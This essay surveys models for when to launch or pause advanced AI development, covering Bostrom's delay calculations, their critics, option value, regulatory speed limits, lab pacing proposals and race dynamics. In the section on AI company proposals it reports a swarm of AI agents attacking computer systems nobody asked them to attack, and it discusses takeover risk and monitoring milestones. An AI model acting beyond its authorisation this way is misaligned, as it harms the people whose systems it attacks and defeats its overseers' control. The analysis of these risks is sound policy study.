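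When life after a success is also much better, impatience has the opposite effect, because each year of waiting postpones the better life. But however good that life would be, the threshold can't go above (*m*<sub>0</sub> + *ρ*)/(*m*<sub>0</sub> + *ρ* + *r*), or 34% in the example. Beyond a certain point, making that life even better only makes people want to be sure of reaching it, and either a failed launch or a long wait could stop them.

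To account for risk aversion, Bostrom values a life of *x* discounted, quality-adjusted years at *x*<sup>0.74</sup>, based on studies of how people value longer lives. Doubling those years then makes the life only about 67% more valuable. In this example, accounting for risk aversion adds less than two years to the best delay.

Progress in ordinary medicine could matter far more. If it cut the death rate by 90% without any superintelligence, the best delay in the basic model would rise from 9 years to 32. The critics who want more research on ageing have a good point, since a cure would allow a lot more time for safety work. Bostrom agrees that such a breakthrough would justify longer delays, but he doesn't estimate how likely one is.

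### Why hurry first and pause later?

The rate of progress in safety work may vary over time. Before a superintelligent system exists, researchers have to study weaker systems and guess which findings will carry over. Once it exists, they can study it directly and use it to help with the work. Bostrom therefore expects progress to be fastest just after that point, as in his testing model, and then to slow as only the hard problems remain.

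Suppose, with invented rates, that the risk is 30% when the system first exists. It then falls at a rate of 90% a year for three months, 50% a year for the next year, and 10% a year after that. The risk is 17% after the initial three-month burst of progress and about 8% a year later. Once progress slows to 10% a year, waiting is worthwhile only if the risk is above 19%, so it is then time to launch. With steady progress of 10% a year and no burst, people would launch later, after four and a half years, and at a higher risk of 19%.

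A year of work before the system exists is worth less. If it reduces the eventual launch risk by a tenth, the risk falls by one percentage point, from about 9.4% to 8.4%, but by Bostrom's figures 2.5% of the people now alive would die during that year. So he favours moving quickly until the system exists and then pausing before its full release, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In most of his scenarios, the best pause lasts from a few months to a few years.

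The advice to hurry depends on counting only existing people. On Binder's figures, a year of waiting adds only about a tenth of a percentage point of danger, so someone who mainly wants humanity to survive has no reason to rush the early work. Both models support a pause once the system exists, although Binder's would often make it much longer. (Bostrom also lists many ways in which a real pause could go wrong, for example by moving the work to less careful developers.)

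### Objections to the person-affecting calculation

The mathematician Olle Häggström, who counts Bostrom among his greatest influences, found the 2026 paper alarming. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that the paper counts only people alive today and only their well-being, when many of them also care about future generations. He thinks most people would not accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI disaster in exchange for a thousand-year life. He cites no survey, but it would be surprising if many people accepted 19%.

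Häggström also objects that the paper doesn't mention consent. A patient chooses to have surgery, whereas a few people would decide on a launch that risks everybody's life. He would require a solid majority of the world's population to agree. This is a serious weakness in the surgery analogy that no adjustment to the formula would fix.

He does overstate one complaint, that the models sometimes imply launching immediately is best even at a risk of 95%. In the basic model, that happens only if safety work would reduce the risk by less than about 0.06% a year, so that waiting is almost useless.

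Bostrom says in the paper that he leaves the impersonal view for future work and that his analysis doesn't by itself support any policy. He has also said he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, though it might be one part of a more plausible view. Häggström sees such disclaimers as a way to make a bold case while being able to retreat to a modest one. Bostrom responds to the point that people care about others by saying that we love our parents as well as our children, so the effects on timing roughly cancel out. This answers the point about families but doesn't address concern for future generations.

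Caring a little about those generations makes a big difference, because near the best date for existing people, postponing the launch takes little from them and removes a lot of the danger to humanity. In the example with a starting risk of 50%, that date gives existing people an average of 910 years. If they would give up a tenth of that for the sake of later generations, they could wait nearly 20 years and launch at a risk of about 6% instead of 19%.

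Another objection concerns how the deaths are distributed. Bostrom notes that the launch risk could stand for the expected fraction of people who die, so his model treats a 19% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to a launch that is certain to kill 19% of people and give the rest very long lives. Most of us would be horrified by a launch that was certain to kill so many. Yet anyone who cares at all about humanity's future should think the 19% chance of killing everyone is worse, because it might leave no survivors. If we would never agree to the certain deaths, it is hard to see why we should accept the risk of extinction.

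Bostrom has replied that he never meant the calculation to show that such risks are acceptable. He adds that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from letting technology advance, and that some people object to unequal outcomes even when everyone had the same chance. These are good reasons to distinguish the two launches, and also to doubt that average lifespan should decide the matter.

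In the models, failure is also no worse than death. If a failed launch could leave people in a condition just bad enough to offset 1,400 good years, the threshold would halve to about 9%, and the delay would grow from 9 years to 16.

In the basic model, the launch isn't postponed forever if later generations repeat the calculation, because the recommended delay shrinks as the risk falls. In the example, the initial delay is about nine years. After five years, the risk has fallen from 50% to 30%, and the formula gives a remaining delay of a little over four years, exactly as planned.

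The risk-averse version is less stable. Its best delay is 8.4 years, but someone who redoes the calculation at the end of that time will get a further delay of just over a year. The new calculation leaves out the years people have lived since the first one, so all the years it counts are again at risk. People can avoid this by committing to the original plan.

Bostrom describes other ways a postponement could become permanent. People may put off a frightening launch each time the date arrives. Or the people in charge may always be too young and healthy to want to take the risk soon. He thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay, but he worries more about it if there is a single dominant developer or an international body with wide discretion.

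### How much is extra wealth worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) considers a different benefit, faster economic growth. He supposes that AI raises consumption by 10% for each year of use and has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Society has to choose how long to use it.

His answer depends on the ratio of the value of a year of life to a year's consumption, which is about six in the United States today. Another year of AI is worth its risk as long as this ratio is below the growth rate divided by the yearly risk, which is ten here. The ratio rises as people get richer, and once it passes ten, another year of AI is no longer worth the risk.

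How quickly the ratio rises depends on the curvature of utility, meaning how fast extra consumption loses its value. With logarithmic utility, each doubling of consumption is worth the same amount, and the ratio rises very slowly. If the yearly risk of extinction is 1%, society should then use the AI for 40 years, until people are 55 times as rich, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. With a curvature of 2, utility has a ceiling, and society should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the total risk is 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, society shouldn't use the AI at all in either case.

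Jones also calculates the largest one-off risk of extinction that would be worth taking for various benefits.

| Curvature of utility | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 (logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With a curvature of 2, even infinite consumption would raise the value of a year of life only from 6 units to 7, and ordinary growth would provide part of that increase anyway. So no amount of wealth can justify a risk much above 7%. This limit doesn't apply to gains in lifespan, because each extra year is worth about as much as each year a catastrophe would take away. That helps explain why such high risks are acceptable in Bostrom's models, where success makes life 35 times as long.

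In Jones's model, people who care more about the far future accept less risk of extinction if AI only makes people richer. But if AI also halves the death rate, they may accept a risk above 90%, because every future generation lives longer too. This assumes that a larger population is better in proportion to its size. In another example, doubling everyone's lifespan eventually doubles the population, and a utilitarian who doesn't discount the future would accept a 50% chance of extinction in exchange. Jones notes that many people find extinction much worse than separate deaths that give each individual the same chance of dying, which would lower the acceptable risk in all these cases.

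Jones holds the risk fixed, so waiting has no benefit. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* (Houlden, 2024) adds safety progress during a pause and economic growth of 2% a year without AI. That growth makes AI less attractive and, with nearly logarithmic utility, cuts the best period of AI use from 37 years to 15.

Houlden then considers a six-month pause that reduces the yearly risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%. In the best case, this raises the discounted value of the future by 3.27%, but in most cases the postponed growth is worth more than the added safety. A further table seemed to show that even a pause of ideal length was rarely worthwhile. In August 2025, Houlden reported that the code behind that table had mistakenly chosen the best pause among similar ones instead of the best overall. The corrected version recommends pauses that the original missed, so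 the original table is poor evidence against pausing.

### Can faster progress be safer?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that speeding up technology in general often lowers the total chance of catastrophe. Suppose a society has to pass through a stage of technology with a 0.2% risk of catastrophe each year before it reaches a safe stage. If the dangerous stage lasts 50 years, the total risk is about 10%. Doubling the pace of progress shortens the stage to 25 years and lowers the risk to about 5%.

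If no safe stage lies ahead, a catastrophe is certain at any speed, so going faster can't make it more likely. The claim that a safe stage does lie ahead needs defending, and the defence rests on policy. Richer societies should spend more on safety, so the yearly risk may rise at first and then fall, even if each new technology is more dangerous than the last. The danger in this model comes from technology, unlike in the earlier paper that Thorstad criticised, but the argument still relies on governments responding fairly sensibly.

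The argument also applies only when all technologies speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which speeding up only the dangerous ones reduces the chance of long-run survival to zero. Going faster doesn't reduce transition risk either, since running a dangerous experiment ten years sooner doesn't make it safer. The argument is therefore a poor reason to launch a particular system early. A pause for safety work delays one dangerous step while the work that makes it safer continues.

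In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) combines the danger of using a powerful AI system with the danger of building a stronger one. Pausing development stops the second danger during the pause, but the systems already in use remain dangerous. Gan asks whether a regulator can promise to limit both the monthly risk and the delay without knowing how productive safety research will be.

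In Gan's main scenario, the most advanced system would have 57 times the permitted monthly risk without any safety research. Getting it under the limit means halving the risk almost six times. If a laboratory devoted all its computing power to safety, each halving would take about three months at the assumed productivity, so the work would take at least 17 months. The programme can last at most 30 months, which is the 18 it would take at full speed plus a year's delay. If research is less than 57% as productive as assumed, no plan can meet both the risk limit and the 30-month deadline.

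One plan is to spend the first months entirely on safety and then follow the original development schedule. Because computing power quadruples each year in the scenario, a laboratory that starts a year late can keep to that schedule with an eighth of its computers instead of half, and use the rest for more safety research. Gan calculates that such a plan would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, even if research were only just productive enough for the laboratory to keep both promises. Customers would lose 13% of the value of the laboratory's services over five years.

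These percentages are based on the judgements of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, because nobody has measured how quickly safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe. The simpler models also depend on this unmeasured rate. With a starting risk of 50%, under Bostrom's basic formula it is best to launch at once if the risk falls by 1% a year and to wait about nine years if it falls by 10% a year. Under Binder's formula, the best delay is 170 years at the 1% rate and 38 years at the 10% rate.

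## Can one act in stages instead of choosing between now and later?

In most of the models so far, an act happens all at once, on whatever date people choose. Many acts can instead be done in stages. A company can sell a product in one city before selling it everywhere, and a laboratory can run a small version of an experiment first. Whether this helps depends mainly on what people can learn from a small step that they couldn't learn by waiting.

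Economists first studied the value of waiting to learn in decisions about land. A developer who leaves a valley alone this year can still flood it next year, but can't restore it after flooding it. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that this irreversibility gives waiting an extra value if people will learn more about what the valley is worth. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. Arrow and Fisher called the extra value *quasi-option value*, though many writers say option value. According to the OECD, it arises only when there is uncertainty, the act is irreversible, and people have a chance to learn more.

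In an invented example, a project gains 100 if it is safe and loses 1,000 if it is harmful, and it has a 5% chance of being harmful. The stakes, meaning the difference between the two outcomes, are 1,100, so acting now has an expected value of 100 − 0.05 × 1,100 = 45. Waiting a year would reduce the benefit by a tenth.

| Plan | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Act now | 45 |
| Wait, learn the truth, and act only if the project is safe | 85.5 |
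| Wait, learn nothing, and act anyway | 35.5 |

Someone who ignores the chance of learning compares 45 for acting now with 35.5 for waiting, and acts at once. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, say that cost-benefit analysts often make this mistake because they replace uncertain quantities with their averages. The correction is the option value, the difference between the value of waiting with learning and the value of waiting without it. Here it is 50, the expected harm that the knowledge prevents. Subtracting it from the value of acting now leaves −5, which is less than 35.5, so the project should wait.

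An irreversible act therefore needs more than a positive expected value to justify it. This project has a positive expected value whenever the chance of harm is below 9.1%. But if waiting a year would reveal whether the project would cause harm, acting at once is best only when that chance is below about 1%. Waiting can be worthwhile even if it probably won't reveal the answer. With a 5% chance of harm, waiting is better than acting now if the chance of learning the truth during the year is more than 19%.

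Fisher and Hanemann stress that an irreversible act can still be the right one. If people can reverse an act, the case for waiting may disappear. Suppose the staff could shut down a harmful project after losing only 100 instead of 1,000. Acting at once would then be worth 90, which is 4.5 more than waiting a year for certain knowledge, so the staff should spend no more than 4.5 on the ability to shut the project down. If waiting would teach them nothing, their best alternative would be to act now without that ability, which is worth 45, so the ability would add another 45.

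*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) similarly recommends that governments avoid overregulating AI in the short term while building the ability to regulate it competently if the need becomes clear. That ability is much less useful if the harm arrives before anyone can use it.

### How big should a trial be?

In the example, the staff learn the truth without starting the project. Fisher and Hanemann call this independent learning. Learning is dependent if it comes only from doing some of the project. For example, an oil company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is enough oil off the coast of California. But biologists can find out whether a forest contains medicinal plants without anyone cutting it down. Fisher and Hanemann thought that learning was more often independent in decisions about the environment. Dependent learning is a reason to do part of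 a project now.

Suppose the staff would learn nothing by waiting, but running a tenth of the project for a year would show whether it is harmful. If it is safe, the trial gains 10, and the other nine tenths gain 81 a year later. If it is harmful, the trial loses 100 and the staff stop. This plan is worth 0.95 × 91 − 0.05 × 100 = 81.45, nearly twice as much as doing the whole project now. It is slightly worse than learning the same thing by waiting, because the trial does some harm if the project is harmful.

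The smallest trial would be best if a trial of any size gave the full answer, but larger trials usually show more. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some simple conclusions about option value need changing when people can choose how much to develop. For example, if each hundredth of a harmful project has an independent 10% chance of exposing the problem within the year, and the staff go ahead with the rest if they find nothing wrong, then a trial of one hundredth has a 90% chance of leading to the full project, while a trial of one tenth has about a 35% chance.

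| Share of the project in the trial | Chance of exposing a harmful project | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| No trial, all at once | – | 45 |
| 1% | 10% | 40.5 |
| 5% | 41% | 55.4 |
| 10% | 65% | 65.8 |
| 23% | 91% | 72.8 |
| 50% | 99.5% | 65.1 |

The best trial here covers about 23% of the project. A 1% trial is worse than no trial, because it postpones nearly all the benefit and would probably miss the problem.

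### When do trials fail?

The staged plan worked because a tenth of the project did only a tenth of the harm. Some harms don't shrink with the size of the project. If a microbe can spread from person to person, releasing a little of it may be as bad as releasing a lot. In the example, if a one-tenth trial risks the full loss of 1,000, the staff learn the truth too late to prevent that loss, and the trial is worth only 36.45, less than doing everything at once.

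Other harms appear only at full scale. A bridge may carry one lorry safely and collapse under fifty. In such cases, a small trial will go well whether or not the project is harmful, so its success is no evidence of safety. The staged plan is again worth 36.45, because the staff have postponed most of the benefit without preventing any of the harm. In practice it could be worth less, since a successful trial may persuade people to drop other checks that would have found the problem.

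A harm may also appear only at large scale and after a long time. If a drug causes a rare illness after ten years, a large trial lasting one year won't show it, and neither will a ten-year trial with fifty patients.

### Why put a limit on speed?

According to *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman studied a case in which nobody's decisions affect what society learns about a new technology, while Joshua Gans assumed that people learn about it only if they adopt it. By Fisher and Hanemann's reasoning, Acemoglu and Lensman's case favours holding back, while Gans's assumption favours some early use.

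*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a company that learns both as time passes and as it scales up a technology. In each period, the company decides how far to scale up, and it can never scale back down. It knows at least as much as the regulator, and possibly much more, but its interests differ from society's because it may not bear all of the harm or may get an outsized share of the gains.

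In the earlier example, suppose the company receives the whole gain of 100 but bears only a tenth of the loss. It would go ahead at any risk below 50%, although the project is bad for society at any risk above 9.1%. The regulator can't simply ban the project above 9.1%, because the company may be the only one that knows the risk.

Koh and Sanguanmoo's solution is an *adaptive speed limit*, a cap on how far the company may scale up in each period. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology itself and had only its own information, and raises it faster or slower as it learns more.

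They prove that no system of caps, taxes or subsidies gives society a better guarantee in the worst case. The worst case here covers everything the company might learn and every way in which its interests might differ from society's, within the model's assumptions. There are two steps to the argument:

- The company might know nothing that the regulator doesn't. Then no rule can do better for society than the regulator's own best path.
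- If the company does know more, it might choose to go slower than the cap. Since it is keener on the technology than society is, it will do this only when its information makes caution good for society too.

If there are finitely many levels of technology, the speed limit is also the only *time-consistent* rule with this guarantee. Under a time-consistent rule, the regulator never reaches a point at which a different rule would clearly be better from then on, so it has no reason to abandon its commitment.

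The guarantee is only that society does at least as well as it would if the regulator set the pace itself, which may not be very well if the regulator knows little. It holds only if the regulator can observe how far the company has scaled up and stop it at the cap.

A tax on each step of development can work much worse than a hard quota. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's 2024 model, where learning comes only from development, the worst case for such a tax resembles a technology whose harms are rare but extreme. The company grows more confident the longer it goes without a disaster, and it stays just confident enough to continue when a regulator with the same evidence would stop. The loss to society can then be unlimited. A hard quota prevents this by making the company stop at a set point, however confident it is.

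### Can a regulator limit both the risk and the delay?

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, proposes four ways in which the US government could slow the development of the most advanced AI:

1. Pause improvements temporarily, with companies using all their computing power to serve customers.
2. Require companies to devote minimum shares of their computing power to customers and to safety research that they publish, for example 70% and 25%.
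3. Let companies use an AI model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier.
4. Cap the existential risk that each company may cause, for example at 1% a month, with outside assessors judging the risk.

The group thinks the cap would be best if the assessors did their job well, because it rewards companies for anything that makes AI safer and could let them go faster where that is safe. But the companies would put pressure on the assessors, and showing that a risk estimate is biased is much harder than checking how a company uses its computers.

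A cap of 1% a month also permits a lot of danger. If three companies each ran that risk, the chance of catastrophe would be about 42% over 18 months and about 60% over 30 months. The AI Futures Project itself calls the threshold enormously high and contrasts it with the American aviation standard of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. It proposes the cap because, in its example, development at full speed would carry a 75% risk of an irreversible AI takeover.

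Gan builds on these judgements in the scenario described earlier, which combines a cap on risk with a deadline. The deadline allows a year's delay, because the AI Futures Project thinks China would take about that long to catch up if the United States stopped. A regulator can promise to meet both the cap and the deadline only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as assumed.

Even 57% may not be enough, because that figure is based on using all computing power for safety for all 30 months, which leaves none for developing the system. Gan's plan of a year of pure safety research, followed by the original development schedule, keeps both promises if research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. Between 57% and 69%, it is unclear from Gan's results whether any plan would work.

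At 69%, the plan has the 8% risk of catastrophe and the 13% loss of services already mentioned, and customers would get no service at all for the first 30 months. If the regulator could be sure that research was as productive as assumed, seven and a half months of pure safety work would be enough. Customers would then lose only 4.1% of services, and the risk would again be about 8%. Better evidence about safety research would therefore greatly reduce the loss of services needed to keep the promises.

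Many people would think 75% is too high a risk for full speed, since the surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites give medians of 5–10%. A lower starting risk leaves the 57% and 69% limits unchanged if the regulator tightens the cap in proportion, and makes the cap easier to meet if it stays the same.

The cap and the deadline alone don't guarantee a low risk. In Gan's scenario, the cap allows three companies a combined hazard of about 4.9% a month. If the hazard stayed at the cap for 30 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 77%, slightly higher than at full speed. The plan's risk is much lower because the hazard stays well below the cap until near the end.

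Slowing down can increase the risk if safety research achieves nothing. Gan adjusts the rules so that each uses the full year of permitted delay. Without any safety progress, the minimum shares of computing power would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because people would spend longer living alongside dangerous systems. Restricting AI research to older models would raise it by 16.8 points, because the extra time would come late, when the systems are most dangerous.

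Researchers also disagree about when to take the extra time. The AI Futures Project wants most of it late in development, when stronger models can help with safety research and going too fast is most dangerous. In Gan's model, starting early is usually better. Pausing for a year at the beginning and using the freed computing power for safety research cuts the modeled chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%, because what researchers learn during the pause makes every later model safer.

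Starting early remains best even if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end. Gan finds a clear advantage in waiting only if half of the early knowledge also stops being useful as models advance. Pausing after about nine months is then best, but it leaves a 27% risk instead of 30%, a small gain. A strict cap may also rule out a late pause, because the company could exceed the cap before the pause begins.

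### What have AI companies proposed?

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn far more from today's models, and that even an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. This is a case of dependent learning, since researchers had to build the stronger models before they could study them.

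He also describes a recent incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The attack did little damage, but Amodei believes that a more capable swarm with similar motives could have caused a catastrophe. If he is right, this danger appeared on a small scale first, as it must for a trial to be useful, but the next one may not.

Amodei wants companies to slow down without halting. He proposes first placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, then coordinating among democratic countries and eventually worldwide. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) adds principles for legislation, including a speed limit on the use of AI to improve AI.

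Anthropic has adopted a small version of that limit. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model for research on making future models more capable. The wait could lengthen over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei proposes that the law set a wait of 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic has also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks (Parekh, *AI*, 2026).

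In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from extremely dangerous AI, which he considers optimistic. Six waits of 14 days would total only 12 weeks. Waits of 60 to 90 days would total a year to a year and a half, close to the extra time Amodei hopes for. The real delay would be shorter in both cases, because staff could continue the research with older models.

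Häggström also compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks the driver needs to stop, and that slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour isn't enough. The comparison is fair if the danger comes without warning. But a driver who can see a few metres ahead can brake in time at a low enough speed, so the dispute is partly about how much warning researchers would get.

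OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and require safeguards before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Unlike a waiting period, which fixes the delay and lets the risk vary, this plan would fix the risk, and nobody would know in advance how long each step would take.

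Such limits need a measure of how capable a model is. According to Stanciuc's *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next fragment of a text. Lower scores are better. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives the logarithm of the score as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems. Under Pachocki's plan, companies wouldn't cross the first limit until their monitoring of AI behaviour had reached a specific milestone.

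Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December 2026. He welcomed the idea of comparing progress, but pointed out that each company tests its models on its own private code, so their scores aren't comparable. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Warns of AI Arms Race* (2026) adds that Kaplan thinks companies could game the measure, and that Anthropic would rather use several measures together. Pachocki replies that the usual benchmarks are also easy to game.

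Kaplan's most serious objection is that perplexity measures only the first stage of training. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same perplexity, about 0.904 on the logarithmic scale, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. The difference comes from later training, in which developers reward a model for good answers. A limit on perplexity alone would have put both models on the same step. Kaplan warns that such a limit would also encourage companies to do more of this later training, which he thinks may be the more dangerous way to make progress.

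## What changes when a rival will act if you wait?

A developer that slows down to do more safety work has to consider what less cautious developers will do in the meantime. If one of them launches a dangerous system first, the extra work may protect nobody.

In Binder's model, one careful actor wants only to maximise the chance that humanity reaches a safe future. As before, *p* is the launch risk, *r* is the fraction by which safety work reduces it each year, and *m* is the yearly chance that another catastrophe wipes out humanity. Now suppose a rival launches at a rate of *q* a year, its launch would kill everyone with probability *R*, and whoever launches first settles the outcome.

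Without the rival, a year of waiting gains about *rp* and loses about *m*(1 − *p*). With the rival, waiting also loses about *q*(*R* − *p*), because the rival may launch first, and the chance of success is then 1 − *R* instead of 1 − *p*.

The gain equals the losses when

*p* = (*m* + *qR*)/(*r* + *m* + *q*).

The actor should wait while its launch risk is above this threshold and launch once the risk falls to it. Suppose *m* is 0.1% and *r* is 10.5%, so the launch risk falls by about a tenth each year. Without a rival, *q* is zero and the threshold is about 1%, as in Binder's model. With a rival that launches at a rate of 20% a year and has a 30% risk of killing everyone, the threshold rises to about 20%.

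| Rival's launch rate | Threshold if rival's risk is 10% | If it is 30% | If it is 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | 3.8% | 10% | 20% |
| 20% a year | 6.9% | 20% | 40% |
| 50% a year | 8.4% | 25% | 50% |

The threshold is a weighted average of the 1% that applies without a rival and the rival's own risk. The sooner the rival is likely to launch, the more weight its risk gets. So a rival never justifies launching at a higher risk than its own, and a rival that would wait for a risk of 1% is no reason to hurry. In the main example, the careful actor should prefer the rival to go first while its own risk is still above 30%.

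### When both sides reason like this

Suppose two laboratories have each reduced their risk to just under 20%. Each believes the other's risk is 30% and that the other may launch at a rate of 20% a year. According to the formula, both should launch now. Neither has reasoned badly, but humanity ends up with a risk of nearly 20%.

If each laboratory could be sure that the other would hold back, both would keep refining for another 29 years, until the risk was about 1%. The total chance of disaster, including other catastrophes during the wait, would be about 4%. Neither laboratory can get that result unless the other waits too.

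Both laboratories are also wrong about each other, since each has a risk of 20%, not 30%. If they knew they were equally safe and making equal progress, *q*(*R* − *p*) would be zero, and the rivalry wouldn't shorten the wait. A race between actors who care only about humanity's survival therefore depends on at least one of them thinking it is safer than its rival. Companies and governments also want to win, and that can make them hurry even if they think their rivals are just as careful.

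### Skimping on safety to finish first

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, gave an early model of a race in which teams want to win. A journal published a version in 2016. The model works like this:

1. Each of *n* teams has an ability to build AI, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and *μ*.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Its score is its ability minus *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI.
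3. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise.
4. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI works. The number *e* measures the enmity between teams. If it is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

A large *μ* means that ability mostly decides who wins, so a team gains little by cutting corners. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing its own safety level while the others keep theirs. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

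| Teams | Enmity | *μ* | Teams know nobody's ability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity usually make a disaster more likely and, more surprisingly, so does more information. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks that it wouldn't have if it didn't know its own ability. If the teams know where they all stand, a strong team will also take risks when a rival is close behind. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leading team chooses a safety level of only 0.3, which gives it a 70% chance of causing a disaster. At any higher safety level, the second team could profitably overtake it by taking more risk.

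The danger is lowest when no team knows any team's ability, including its own. The other numbers determine whether the danger is greater when teams know only their own ability or when they know everyone's, as the last row shows.

In this model, teams choose their safety level once and can't respond to each other's choices. So although the model shows that knowing who is ahead can be dangerous, it doesn't address whether rivals should be able to check each other's conduct.

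### Does a bigger disaster deter anyone?

Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that once a race is under way, the prospect of a failure that would be terrible for all developers is not enough to make them hold back.

Two identical players can launch an AI worth *V*. Launching costs *I*. It succeeds with probability *π*, and if it fails, each player loses *D*. In the simplest version, the winner takes the whole prize, so the two players can expect:

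- First to launch: *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*
- Second: −(1 − *π*)*D*

The expected loss from a disaster, (1 − *π*)*D*, appears in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. Being first is better whenever *V* is greater than *I*/*π*, however large *D* is.

In an invented example, *π* is 80%, *I* is 1 and *D* is 100. Each player prefers launching first to coming second if the prize is worth more than 1.25. If it is worth 10, launching first has an expected value of −13 and coming second −20. The player who launches does better than with no launch at all only if the prize is worth more than about 26. Counting both players' losses, that threshold is about 51. Tan calls the range from 1.25 to about 26, where players launch at an expected loss to themselves, the "suicide region". Making the disaster ten times worse greatly widens this region, because the upper limit rises to about 251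 while the lower limit stays at 1.25.

The argument depends on the assumption that somebody will launch. If neither player launched, both would get zero, which is better than −13 or −20. Tan makes the same point by comparing the race with a nuclear standoff. A country that doesn't strike first can expect to survive, so the risk of disaster is only a reason not to strike, and a worse disaster is a stronger deterrent. Tan also cites Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), who found that restraint can be stable if the players are still deciding whether to race and would lose more from the disaster than they would gain by being first.

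A player who believes it is safer than its rival has a further reason to hurry. If its chance of success is 80% and it estimates its rival's at 70%, launching first reduces its own expected loss by 10. Tan calls this reduction the "saviour premium". With these numbers, the player would launch even if the prize were worth nothing. The premium grows with *D*, so the players who worry most about a disaster can have the strongest motive to race.

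Tan proposes sharing the prize and making the launcher liable for failures. In the example, if the loser received about 49% of the prize, neither player would launch until it was worth 51. Charging only the launcher a penalty of 200 for failure would have the same effect. Nobody could collect the penalty after human extinction, but Tan replies that it could still deter an unsafe launch because lesser disasters would come from the same kind of failure.

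### When the most optimistic actor decides

A launch can come too early even if nobody cares about winning. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine twenty countries that could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles. They all want what is best for the world, and each makes its own estimate of the benefits and harms. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth thinks the benefits are larger than the harms and goes ahead.

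Suppose an act has a true value of −1, and each actor's estimate equals that value plus a random error, which follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each actor has a 16% chance of thinking the act would do good. If any of them can do it alone, the chance that somebody does rises quickly with the number of actors.

| Actors who could act alone | Chance that someone acts |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
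| 2 | 29% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 20 | 97% |

The actor with the highest estimate decides what happens. That estimate tends to be further off when there are more actors, even though the average estimate is still about right with twenty. Bostrom and colleagues call this the *unilateralist's curse*. It resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth.

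Actors who understand the unilateralist's curse can correct for it without talking to each other. Each should ask what the act is probably worth if everyone else has decided against it. In an example where good and bad acts are equally common, two actors should each require an estimated value above 0.54 instead of zero, and four should each require a value above 1. With that threshold, the chance that one of the four does the harmful act falls from 50% to about 9%. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* objects that people often talk as if the curse affected everyone, even actors rational enough to make this correction.

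Bostrom and colleagues recommend a principle of conformity, under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the bias. They can do this by discussing the evidence, deferring to others, or raising their own standards. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* replies that history doesn't support the principle, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede this. The calculation doesn't settle that dispute, because it covers only acts that are actually harmful. When an act is good but most people are too timid to try it, it helps to have many actors who can go ahead alone.

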